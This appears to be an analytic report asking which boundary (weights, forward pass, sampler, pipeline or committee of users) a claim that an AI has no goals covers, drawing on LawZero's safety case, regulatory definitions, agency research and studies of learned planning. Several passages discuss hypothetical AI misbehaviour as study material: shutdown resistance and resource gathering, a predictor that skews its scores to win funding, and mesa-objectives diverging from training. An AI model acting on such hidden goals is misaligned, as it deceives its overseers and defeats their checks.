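# Which System Boundary a Claim That an AI System Has No Goals Refers To

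## What the claim says, and five systems it could be about

Some AI designers want to build systems that have no goals. AI safety theorists have long argued that a capable system pursuing almost any goal will also tend to resist shutdown and gather resources and influence, because doing so helps it achieve that goal. A system without goals would lack this motive. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing one such design, called the Scientist AI. Its central component is a program that estimates how probable statements about the world are.

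LawZero's researchers have worded their claim in slightly different ways. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) describes the system LawZero's researchers hope to build as highly intelligent yet "incapable of holding or pursuing goals of its own". LawZero's July announcement of a formal safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), uses nearly the same wording. The safety case itself, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), argues that their Predictor can forecast what agents will do without being an agent that selects its outputs to achieve something. Its abstract ends with the qualification that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". In this report, a no-goals claim is any statement that an AI system, or a named part of it, pursues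 no goals of its own.

In the March paper, the claim of having no goals is about the whole Scientist AI, which has two learned parts, an estimator that gives probabilities and a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments. But Fornasiere and colleagues require neutrality only of the estimator, and they accept that the generator may sometimes produce "misleading or self-serving arguments". By July, the claim is about one component, the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor "disinterested", while the announcement still applies that word to the "Scientist AI system". Even "the Predictor" can mean two things, because Bengio and colleagues write Q both for the number a neural network returns directly and for an average over a small set of intermediate statements that a second model, the Explainer, proposes.

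LawZero states openly in its announcement that the argument does not cover larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor. But someone who hears only that "the AI has no goals" cannot tell how much of the system the claim covers, and whether the claim is true may depend on that.

### From a file of numbers to a committee

To distinguish the candidate systems, suppose a regional health service has a model that estimates the probability that a proposed plan will succeed. Someone describes a plan to open a clinic in a certain town by June, and the model returns 0.62. LawZero has similar questions in mind. Fornasiere and colleagues mention whether a spacecraft will reach orbit and whether a policy will lower carbon emissions.

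A system's boundary determines what counts as part of the system, and therefore what its inputs and outputs are. We can draw at least five boundaries around the clinic model, each including more than the last.

The narrowest boundary includes only the weights. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and the weights are the numbers that go into them. Training adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs fit the training data, and they usually stay fixed after that. Together with the network's architecture, which specifies the operations and their order, the weights determine a function from inputs to outputs. No computation takes place within this boundary. The clinic model is a file on a disk that determines the number the network would return for any plan someone could describe.

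A forward pass is a single run of the network, which computes an output from an input. In a language model, the output is a probability distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word). This report uses "predictor" for any model that outputs a probability for a statement or for the next piece of data, so language models in their raw form are predictors too. When the input is the clinic plan, the output is 0.62, and the activations (the intermediate values of the calculation) are discarded.

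Most of the AI output people recognise takes many passes through the model. A sampler is a procedure that runs the model repeatedly, draws outputs from its distributions and may feed them back in or select among them. In a chatbot, the sampler draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If the clinic model can both continue and score text, a sampler can use it to draft fifty versions of the plan, score each one and keep the version with the highest estimate.

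A scaffold is ordinary program code around the model that controls when to call it, what to feed it and what to do with its output. The model together with its scaffold, memory and tools is a pipeline. Tools give the pipeline actuators, which are any channels through which a system's output changes the world, from a robot arm to an email account. LawZero's researchers call the range of available actions "affordances". A scaffold may also contain a guardrail, a check that withholds an output or action predicted to be too harmful. The clinic model's pipeline includes a program that sends enquiries to builders, files their replies and asks the model for a new score whenever a builder drops out.

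The widest boundary includes the users, who choose the questions, read the answers and act on some of them. For example, a funding committee uses software to score plans. It funds those that score above 0.6 and drops the others, and the staff who write the plans soon learn which phrases raise the score.

The same weights can be part of all five systems at once, so a no-goals claim can be true at one boundary and false at another. For example, Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a language model trained to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictive model, but that developers can easily make it goal-directed through scaffolding, instruction tuning (further training on examples of instructions and good responses) or reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Of these three methods, only scaffolding leaves the weights unchanged.

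### A test for a goal

As a working definition, a goal is an outcome that a system's outputs keep bringing about, or would if they took effect, because the outputs adapt when circumstances change. We can test for a goal by fixing the system's boundary, naming a candidate outcome, varying the circumstances, and checking whether the outputs change so that the same outcome still comes about.

Suppose the outcome is "the clinic opens" and the builder goes bankrupt. A forward pass on the updated description returns 0.35 instead of the earlier 0.62. The output has followed the odds, but a lower number does nothing to get the clinic built. The pipeline's program writes to a second builder, and if that builder is too expensive, it tries a smaller building. The pipeline passes the test for this outcome because it finds another route when one is closed. It does this with ordinary code and a model that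 only lowered its estimate.

A system that only outputs numbers can still pass the test for having a goal. For example, a predictor's weights might return a high score for the clinic whenever a high score would win it funding, and a low score in years when the committee reserves its money for projects in trouble. Each answer alone looks like an ordinary forecast, and only the pattern across circumstances shows that the predictor has a goal in the working sense. LawZero's safety case is an attempt to rule out roughly this possibility. The words "or would if they had effect" keep the test usable for a model whose scores nobody reads.

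The test is so easy to pass that a thermostat wired to a heater passes it for the temperature of the room. It can also miss a goal, because the tester has to think of the right outcome and try the right circumstances. No finite number of trials can rule out a goal that appears only in a situation nobody tried.

Other criteria sometimes disagree with this one. Some philosophers require something inside the system that represents the outcome, while others require only that treating the system as a goal-seeker is the best way to predict it. Decision theorists ask whether an entity acts as though it had beliefs and preferences and chose accordingly. Fornasiere and colleagues start from that tradition and count a system as goal-directed if it breaks a prior symmetry by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. Their example is a classifier, a program that sorts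 items into classes. It has no preference if its training score depends only on how much probability it gave to the right answer, but it does have one if the designers double the weight on one class. Under the working test, the classifier with the doubled weight would not yet have a goal, because a fixed lean toward one answer does not adjust to circumstances.

Bengio and colleagues offer a criterion closer to the working test. They write that intention is hard to be sure of but has a statistical signature: the system reliably produces an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would be extremely unlikely to produce. The working test depends instead on whether the outputs adapt.

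We don't need to choose between these criteria here, because applying any of them requires knowing what the system's outputs are, and that depends on where the boundary lies. For example, we can't say whether the system prefers the clinic to open until we specify whether it includes the program that writes to builders.

### Model and system in the official definitions

Regulators have faced a version of this problem because they need to know who owes which duties. They mostly use two categories, the AI model and the AI system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic records and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to see how people distinguish the two. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model". Most of the regulatory definitions derive from the work of the Organisation for Economic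 Co-operation and Development (OECD).

For current neural networks, they propose that a model is the trained parameters plus the architecture, in the narrow sense of the full specification needed to run them. A system is one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects the parts. To classify the pieces of a language model, they ask whether each piece is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. The model includes weights and adapters, which are small sets of extra trained weights that developers attach to a frozen network. It does not include prompts, a database of documents that the system searches, or the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the sampler allows. Filters on inputs or outputs are a doubtful case, because the answer depends on whether they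 contain trained parameters. Agents with memory and tools are clearly systems.

Of the five boundaries, the model in this scheme corresponds to the weights and the system to the pipeline. A forward pass has no category of its own (activations are temporary results, so Sun and colleagues count them as part of neither), and the sampler's settings are outside the model. Users are usually outside the system too, but a 2019 OECD report described a system as sensors, operational logic and actuators, and allowed the sensors and actuators to be human. In Sun and colleagues' credit score example, the scoring software has no actuator, so on a strict reading it is not an AI system by itself. If the bank staff who approve or refuse the loan are included, it becomes a hybrid of people and machine. The clinic committee would count as part of the system in the same way.

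The meaning of "model" has also shifted. In the textbook tradition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, from which the OECD borrowed, an agent's model predicts the results of possible actions, and another part of the agent picks the action. In that sense, "the model has no goals" is close to a truism. By 2024, as Sun and colleagues document, the OECD's explanatory memorandum was using "model" both for that kind of world model and for a policy, the rule that selects actions. Saying that a policy has no goals is a bold claim. LawZero's Predictor is a model in the older sense, which is part of why the no-goals claim is plausible for it and part of why the claim doesn't transfer well to other things called models.

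Company documents are no more consistent. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro, though the document covers product-level safety filtering.

The official definition of an AI system mentions objectives, which raises the question of whether a system must have them to qualify. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines an AI system as a machine that infers from its input, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to produce predictions, decisions or other outputs that can affect a physical or virtual environment. The earlier version referred to "human-defined" objectives, but member countries removed those words in 2023, according to the OECD's *What is AI?*. Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, as quoted in the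 European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), uses the same phrase about objectives and adds that the system is designed for some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment.

That is consistent with an AI system having no goals, because an "objective" requires very little. The OECD lists simple classifiers among the systems with explicit objectives, and the European Commission says an explicit objective may be the optimisation of a cost function or a probability. The clinic model therefore has an explicit objective, accurate estimates, but this implies nothing about whether it works toward getting clinics opened.

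Implicit objectives are closer to goals in the working sense. The European Commission describes them as goals that nobody has stated but that one may deduce from a system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. They can arise, it says, from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. The OECD gives the example of language models trained to imitate human writing, whose engineers may not know what objectives are implicit in the data. This is very close to the worry that Bengio and colleagues call implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified. The official texts allow for such behaviour but do not specify which layer of a system it would belong to.

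The European Commission treats objectives as internal to the system and distinguishes them from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. In its example, a company's virtual assistant has the objective of answering questions accurately, while its intended purpose may be to help a certain department with its work. The clinic model's intended purpose would be to help a committee spend money well. A provider could truthfully report that purpose without saying what the pipeline or the weights are disposed to bring about.

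But the legal line between model and system is an odd one to use for questions about goals. Recital 97 of the AI Act, which the European Commission quotes in its published FAQ, provides that a model is not a system on its own and needs further components, "such as for example a user interface", to become one, so adding a text box is enough. It is hard to see how a text box could give the clinic model a goal, whereas the code that writes to builders clearly might, yet either addition turns the model into a system. Sun and colleagues would not be troubled by this, since they regard the boundary as a way to make sure that no obligation is left unassigned. The European Commission left the difference between models and systems outside the scope of its guidelines.

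Courts may still have to decide which layer a behaviour came from. In September 2025, a district court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. Sun and colleagues report that the court blamed the app's developers rather than the underlying model because components added at the system level had drawn out the behaviour.

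## Why having a goal depends on where the boundary is drawn

The clinic pipeline seems to have a goal that the clinic model lacks. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, defend a much more general version of this idea in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. They use "agency" to mean the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, so their argument also covers goals.

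Abel and colleagues split the definition of an agent that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde published in 2009 into four conditions: an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts what it does to serve them. They argue that to check any of these conditions, an observer has to make a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. Together, the four choices make up a frame.

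### The four choices in a frame

One choice is where to draw the system's boundary. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person wielding a stick. They credit Anna Harutyunyan's 2020 essay *What is an agent?* with the observation that the boundary could plausibly include the stick or leave it out. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the same essay for the point that there is no canonical model of an agent.

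*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that moving the boundary between agent and environment can change the mathematical description of a reinforcement learning system without changing its behavior. For example, a program that learns to play a video game often shrinks the screen image first. We can count the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game, and the program plays the same way in both cases. But much of the theory relies on Q\*, the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given situation and acts optimally afterwards. Q\* depends on which situations the agent can tell apart, which depends on where we draw the boundary.

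Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and one available action, which gives a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. If the agent's inputs distinguish the situations, Q\* is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If the boundary moves so that the inputs no longer distinguish them, there is one situation with a random reward, and Q\* is 0.5. A learner that can only estimate 0.5 is exactly right under the second boundary, and a standard theorem guarantees it an average reward of at least 0.5. Under the first boundary, the same learner's estimate is wrong in both situations, and the theorem guarantees only −0.5, which is uninformative because rewards never fall below 0.

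Another of Jiang's examples is closer to the subject of goals. A game ends in a prize with probability p, which is at least one half, and a good player spends the game trying to raise p. Jiang redescribes the final lottery as a move into one of two rooms, each with its own winning button. A player who can see which room it is in wins every time, so its best policy has no reason to raise p. A player who can't see the room still has to raise it. The best policy therefore works toward a high p on one boundary and is indifferent to p on the other. (Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's Proposition 10 for results of this kind, but that proposition is about whether data can confirm a theoretical assumption. Jiang lists the quantities that vary with the boundary elsewhere in the paper.)

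An observer also has to choose a set of causal variables to decide whether a system is the source of its own actions. Abel and colleagues rely here on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Kenton and colleagues turn this definition into an experimental procedure and illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time.

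The experimenter changes one feature at a time and lets the mouse learn about the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse starts going left. If the ice now usually sends it the wrong way, it sets off away from the cheese. Then the experimenter cuts connections between features. When the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, it stops responding to the location of the cheese, which shows that it was responding in order to affect its position. When its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops responding to the ice, which shows that position mattered only as a means to getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents choose optimally. But the results depend on which variables the model includes. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese, the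 procedure identifies the mouse's position as its goal.

We also have to choose which goals count as meaningful. Abel and colleagues point out that we can describe anything with outputs as pursuing something. A rock, for instance, could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Researchers who try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour face a formal version of this problem. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then optimal. To exclude such answers, they need an extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we should attribute goals where doing so is useful.

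The last choice is what counts as adaptation. A fixed rule that assigns an action to every input could be said to adapt, because different inputs produce different actions, or not to adapt, because the same input always produces the same action. Abel and colleagues think either reading can be legitimate.

"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" describes its argument as purely philosophical and offers neither a rigorous definition of a frame nor a formal proof. It concludes that agency depends on the frame because each condition for agency does, but this doesn't strictly follow. Each condition could hold in some frames without all of them ever holding in the same one, in which case the system would not be an agent in any frame. Most of the paper's claims are also about "many" or "nearly all" systems, which leaves room for some, perhaps including people, that count as agents in every frame a sensible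 observer would choose.

The case for the boundary is the strongest of the four and the least surprising. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that someone might see it as different in kind from the other three, because moving the boundary changes which system we are asking about.

### A thermostat and an open window

For example, a simple heating system might have a sensor that outputs the room's temperature, a switch that closes a circuit whenever the reading is below 20 degrees, and a heater that gives off 2 kilowatts while the circuit is closed. Suppose it is 5 degrees outside and the room loses 50 watts for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. At 20 degrees it loses 750 watts, so the heater runs about three eighths of the time. If someone opens a window and the heat loss doubles, the room cools slightly, the reading drops, and the switch stays closed for longer. The heater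 then runs about three quarters of the time, which keeps the room close to 20 degrees.

If the boundary includes all three parts, the output is heat, and the amount of heat changed so that the outcome stayed the same. The device therefore passes the working test for a room at 20 degrees. When the window opens, the sensor by itself only outputs a lower number, which doesn't warm the room. The switch by itself closes whenever it receives a low reading, even if the reading is false and the room is at 30 degrees.

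A sensor does not pass even when it is connected to the other parts and its falling reading helps keep the room warm. Suppose an electrician reverses the switch, so that low readings turn the heater off. To keep the room at 20 degrees, the sensor would now have to give a high reading when the room is cold. It still gives an accurate low reading, so the heater stays off and the room gets colder.

Kenton and colleagues apply a similar check to the whole thermostat and reach a different verdict. An existing thermostat doesn't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so by their definition it isn't an agent. Part of the disagreement is about whether the heater is inside the boundary. If it is, replacing it damages the system. If it isn't, replacing it changes the system's circumstances, and the thermostat fails to adjust. Their definition is also stricter than the working test because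 it requires the rule itself to change, and the thermostat's rule is always to heat below 20. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* is far more permissive. It counts even a lamp as an agent and treats whether an agent has preferences as a modelling assumption.

Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent by their definition, but a trained policy that no longer changes generally is not. The system boundary can therefore also include the earlier process that produced the system.

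Where the boundary is drawn affects safety arguments. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that aims for clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than real clicks. Earlier researchers had argued that such a system has no incentive to shift its users' opinions. But if developers fitted the user model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model and therefore the recommendations. If the boundary includes that fitting process, the recommender does adapt to its own influence on people.

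### When the parts and the whole disagree

The sensor, the switch and the heater together pass the test for having the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, though none of them passes it alone. So the fact that none of a system's parts has a goal doesn't show that the system has none.

The same mistake is possible with parts that learn. In an actor-critic system, a standard design in reinforcement learning, a critic estimates how much reward each action would bring and an actor picks the action the critic rates highest. In the version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the critic is scored only on how closely its estimate matches the actual reward, and the actor only on the critic's rating of the chosen action. Neither part's score goes up simply because the reward does, yet the two together steer toward high reward. Kenton and colleagues warn that someone who treats the actor as mere machinery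 and analyses only the critic would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world. Like the clinic model, the critic gives estimates and leaves the choosing to something else.

The reverse inference, from a whole without a goal to parts without goals, also fails, though examples are harder to construct because parts with conflicting goals can combine into a whole with a different goal. Suppose two machines that can each heat and cool share a room at temperature T. The first aims for 18 degrees and supplies heat at a rate of k(18 − T), where k is its strength and a negative rate means cooling. The second aims for 22 and supplies k(22 − T). Together they supply 2k(20 − T), which holds the room near 20 degrees, a goal neither machine has.

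The machines cancel only if one pushes the room away from exactly the temperature the other pulls it toward. If the first supplies k(20 − T) and the second k(T − 20), the total is zero at every temperature, and the room's temperature follows the weather. Each machine by itself still adapts to circumstances, one to keep the room at 20 degrees and the other to keep it away from 20. If the first machine is even slightly stronger, some of its pull toward 20 remains.

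Something similar could happen with the clinic model. Its scorer might inflate an estimate whenever that would get a clinic funded, and a correction step might then subtract exactly the amount added. The final scores would not be inflated, and tests of the combined system would find no goal. If a later update removed the correction step, the scorer's goal would start to affect the final scores, although nobody had changed the scorer.

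### Does this make goals arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues call the choices in a frame arbitrary. If an observer can make a goal appear or disappear by moving the system's boundary, perhaps there is no fact about whether the system has one. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) come close to this view in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, where they hold that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

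Rajcic and Søgaard's main argument is about how finely we describe a goal. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and we could refine the description in endless other ways. They also ask us to imagine a black hole in place of the cheese. The mouse ends up in the black hole whichever way it goes, so we can't tell from its movements whether it wanted to.

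One reply is that velocity is relative too, and we don't call it arbitrary. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 metres per second is moving at 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track, and both figures are matters of fact. Similarly, once we fix a boundary, it is a matter of fact whether the system inside it holds the room at 20 degrees.

This reply works well for the boundary alone, and Jiang's results support it. Moving the boundary changes which system we are describing without changing what happens in the room. The optimal policy can vary with the boundary, but the average reward that a given policy earns from the usual starting conditions does not, because anyone can run the policy many times and take the average.

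The comparison is weaker in two other ways. We can convert a velocity between frames by adding the passenger's speed to the train's, but we can't combine verdicts about the sensor, the switch and the heater into a verdict about the whole device without also knowing how the parts connect. Fixing the boundary also settles only one of the four choices in a frame. The working test settles what counts as adaptation, but the tester must still name the outcome, and Rajcic and Søgaard's argument has force on that point.

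Experiments can rule out some descriptions of the thermostat's goal. If we hold a hot lamp near the sensor, the reading stays at or above 20 while the room cools to 16, so the device controls the temperature at the sensor rather than in the room. Further experiments can separate other candidates, but there will always be two descriptions that no experiment has yet told apart. So the question "what is the thermostat's goal?" may have no single complete answer, though we can still fully answer a specific question such as whether it holds the room at 20 when someone opens a window.

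This is a bigger problem for someone who denies that a system has goals than for someone who asserts it, because one robust outcome is enough to show a goal, while a denial has to rule out every robust outcome. If outcomes as trivial as the rock's count, the denial is false of everything. So a no-goals claim needs to specify the kinds of outcome it rules out as well as the boundary.

Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's arguments concerns systems that respond to one another. If two mice are after the same cheese, each mouse's best move may depend on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become intractable. That limits what we can measure, but Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that a failure to measure something isn't evidence of its absence.

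Although whether a system has a goal depends on where the boundary is drawn, the choice of boundary can still be misleading. A driver doing 140 kilometres an hour is stationary relative to the car seat but can still be speeding, because speed limits refer to speed relative to the road. It would be useful to have a similar reference point for claims about goals.

### Proposals for a privileged boundary

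*Discovering Agents* identifies agents from causal structure, which experiments can reveal, but its procedure starts from a set of variables that has already been chosen. Kenton and colleagues give advice on choosing them, for example that it should be clear how to measure and intervene on each variable, and they accept that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure finds an agent. They describe an actor-critic system as two agents with different goals in a detailed model and as a single agent that pursues reward in a coarser one, and they consider both models accurate. The procedure can also miscount agents, because it assigns all the decisions of a human and a robot to one agent when the two share exactly the same goal.

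Judging agency by internal mechanisms instead of behaviour still requires drawing a boundary around the system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues for judging by mechanism because behaviour can be a misleading guide to what happens inside. It also concedes that the line between a system and its environment is fuzzy, especially when one information-processing system operates within another. Most AI products are nested in this way.

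A Markov blanket is a more formal kind of boundary. It is a set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside, so once we know the state of the blanket, we can't learn anything more about the inside by observing the outside. For the thermostat device, the blanket would include the air temperature at the sensor and the heat leaving the heater. Some theorists define an agent as a system whose blanket persists over time. But in a causal model, any set of variables has a Markov blanket. The sensor has one, the switch has one, and so does the whole device, and all of them last for years. We therefore have to pick the system before we can use its blanket to find its inputs and outputs.

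Another approach is to choose the boundary that scores highest on some measure. According to *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026), the most physically meaningful description of an agent is the combination of boundary and internal encoding that scores highest on the paper's measures of intelligence and consciousness. Two measures can peak at different boundaries, and then the rule doesn't select one. Even when it does, the most intelligent grouping of parts may not be the system that anyone uses or has made claims about.

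Perhaps a real agent draws its own boundary. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) describes the regress that could otherwise follow, in which a system needs an outside agent to define its boundary, that agent needs another to define its own, and so on. But the paper sets boundary-drawing aside and focuses on how a system initiates actions. Living cells maintain their own membranes, but engineers decide what goes into a clinic pipeline. This might change for systems that can add to their own tools. Gupta, in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the line between an agent's actions and its observations can shift as the agent gains control over its environment.

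The most practical proposal is to draw the boundary around whatever is deployed. People care about goals because an AI system might resist shutdown or gather resources, and the system that could do so is the one that is running and connected to other systems. This boundary would also stop a developer from answering a question about a product with a fact about one of its components.

Even so, "deployed" doesn't fully specify the boundary. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) starts from a causal definition of agency by Kenton and colleagues and treats an agentic system as an interaction between humans, agents and the external environment, so a deployed system might include its users. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes criteria that exclude any system without a memory that lasts between interactions. By that standard, a product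 decision as small as switching on a memory feature could help turn a non-agent into an agent.

Deployments also change while the weights stay the same. The clinic model might spend a year giving scores to a committee and then become part of the program that writes to builders. A conclusion about whether the first deployment has a goal wouldn't apply to the second, and predicting the second would require examining what the weights can do in other settings.

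## The weights and a single forward pass

A claim that the clinic model's weights have no goals covers the network's output on every possible input, including ones nobody has tried, whereas a claim about a forward pass covers only one computation, such as the one that turned the description of the clinic into 0.62.

The working test for a goal compares outputs across different inputs, so we can apply it to the weights but not to a single pass, which has one input and one output. Comparing that pass with passes on other inputs tests the function that the weights determine. So if a single pass has a goal in any sense, the evidence has to come from how it arrives at its output. For example, the network might work out the consequences of several options and select one because of those consequences.

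### Search inside a network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did all the searching. Image classifiers generally aren't optimizers either, although training has selected them for making few errors.

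Training is a search for weights that score well on what Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. A network can sometimes score well by running its own search on each input. For example, a network that has to solve thousands of mazes might learn to generate routes and compare them. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the objective that guides its search the mesa-objective.

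Programmers don't choose the mesa-objective. Training favours any mesa-objective that does well on the training tasks, which may diverge from the base objective elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to head for doors or for red things, and it would behave the same way in either case until it met a blue door.

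By this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, while the working test looks only at outputs, so the two can give different results. A thermostat passes the working test without searching for anything. A network that reads blurred handwriting might search through candidate words for the likeliest one, but the objective of that search would be only to get the word right, regardless of what happened afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough structure to give a system coherent objectives, though they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Finding search inside a pass is therefore a reason to suspect a goal, but not proof.

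### How much planning fits in one pass

A network has a fixed number of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before it. A forward pass can do an enormous number of calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence.

Complexity theorists have made this limit precise. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) builds on a 2023 result by Merrill and Sabharwal about the transformer, the standard design for language models. A circuit in the class TC⁰ can compute one pass of a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. These circuits have a fixed depth however long the input is, and their size grows only polynomially with the input. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) explains that problems outside this class are inherently sequential, such as working out the final order of five cups after an arbitrarily long series of swaps. Nobody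 has proved that such problems lie outside TC⁰, but most experts believe they do.

The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't establish how much a particular network can do. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) provide figures for real models in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define depth as the number of simple operations in the longest sequence between two points that people can read, such as the input and the next token. Each operation combines at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two steps. A toy network with two hidden layers of four units has a depth of at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

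For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtain an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the text's length adds only 20 steps to the bound. Each step is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and a layer uses many of them, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can reason through thousands of stages. They conclude that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass, since complexity theorists believe that some planning problems have no shallow solution.

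A single forward pass can carry out a few steps of reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. The models had to answer without a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer), so they had to recall 92 and 76 and add them internally. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, were right 128 times out of 128.

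The limit also depends on the network's design. In a recurrent network, which passes internal values from one token to the next, the depth grows with the length of the text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that writes by revising a whole block of text over as many as 48 steps. The bound on its depth is about 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can read the intermediate drafts, and roughly 48 times larger if they can't. Anyone making a safety argument that relies on shallow passes would therefore need to recheck it for each new architecture.

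### Evidence of planning in chess, Sokoban and verse

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the 15-layer policy network without the search. The network takes a position and, in one forward pass, gives a probability for every legal move.

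To find positions that are hard to judge by rules of thumb, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong. This left about 22,500. They then made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on the original position while replacing its activations at one square and one layer with those from the altered position. If this made Leela's answer worse, that square had held information the answer depended on.

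The important square was often one the player would use only later. Each puzzle has a best line of play, consisting of the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. When Jenner and colleagues replaced the layer 10 activations at the landing square of that next move, the log odds of the correct first move fell by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, leaving aside the changed square and the first move's landing square, the most sensitive one in each puzzle produced an average drop of only 0.55. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, which correctly identified the player's next move 92% of the time.

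This is good evidence that Leela uses look-ahead on some hard positions. It doesn't show how often Leela does so, because the puzzles were selected for look-ahead, or that the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that the network makes such comparisons and holds information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but both findings varied greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned priors about which moves are good can override the network's look-ahead in the final choice of move.

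In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error and had no built-in simulator. Their probes could predict from its activations which squares it would later step onto and which way it would push each box. Together, these predictions formed routes across the board.

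To test whether the agent was using these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long way to reach the boxes, and others with a short and a long way to push a box to its target. They then edited the activations to mark the short way as unused and point the agent toward the long one. Edits in the agent's last layer made it solve the level by the long way in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for edits based on random vectors. The agent reached the same outcome by another route, which is the kind of pattern the working test is meant to detect.

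However, this agent is recurrent. It runs three rounds of computation for each move and carries activations over to the next move, and its plans improve if it has to stand still for a few moves first. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the algorithm in a similar recurrent network. The network extends plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When an obstacle blocks a path, negative values spread back along it so that another path can replace it. A better example of planning within one pass is a 24-block network without memory, which Bush and colleagues examined in an appendix. Probes decoded its plans for the boxes with increasing accuracy up to about the tenth block, and its plans for its own movements up to about the sixteenth. Bush and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary.

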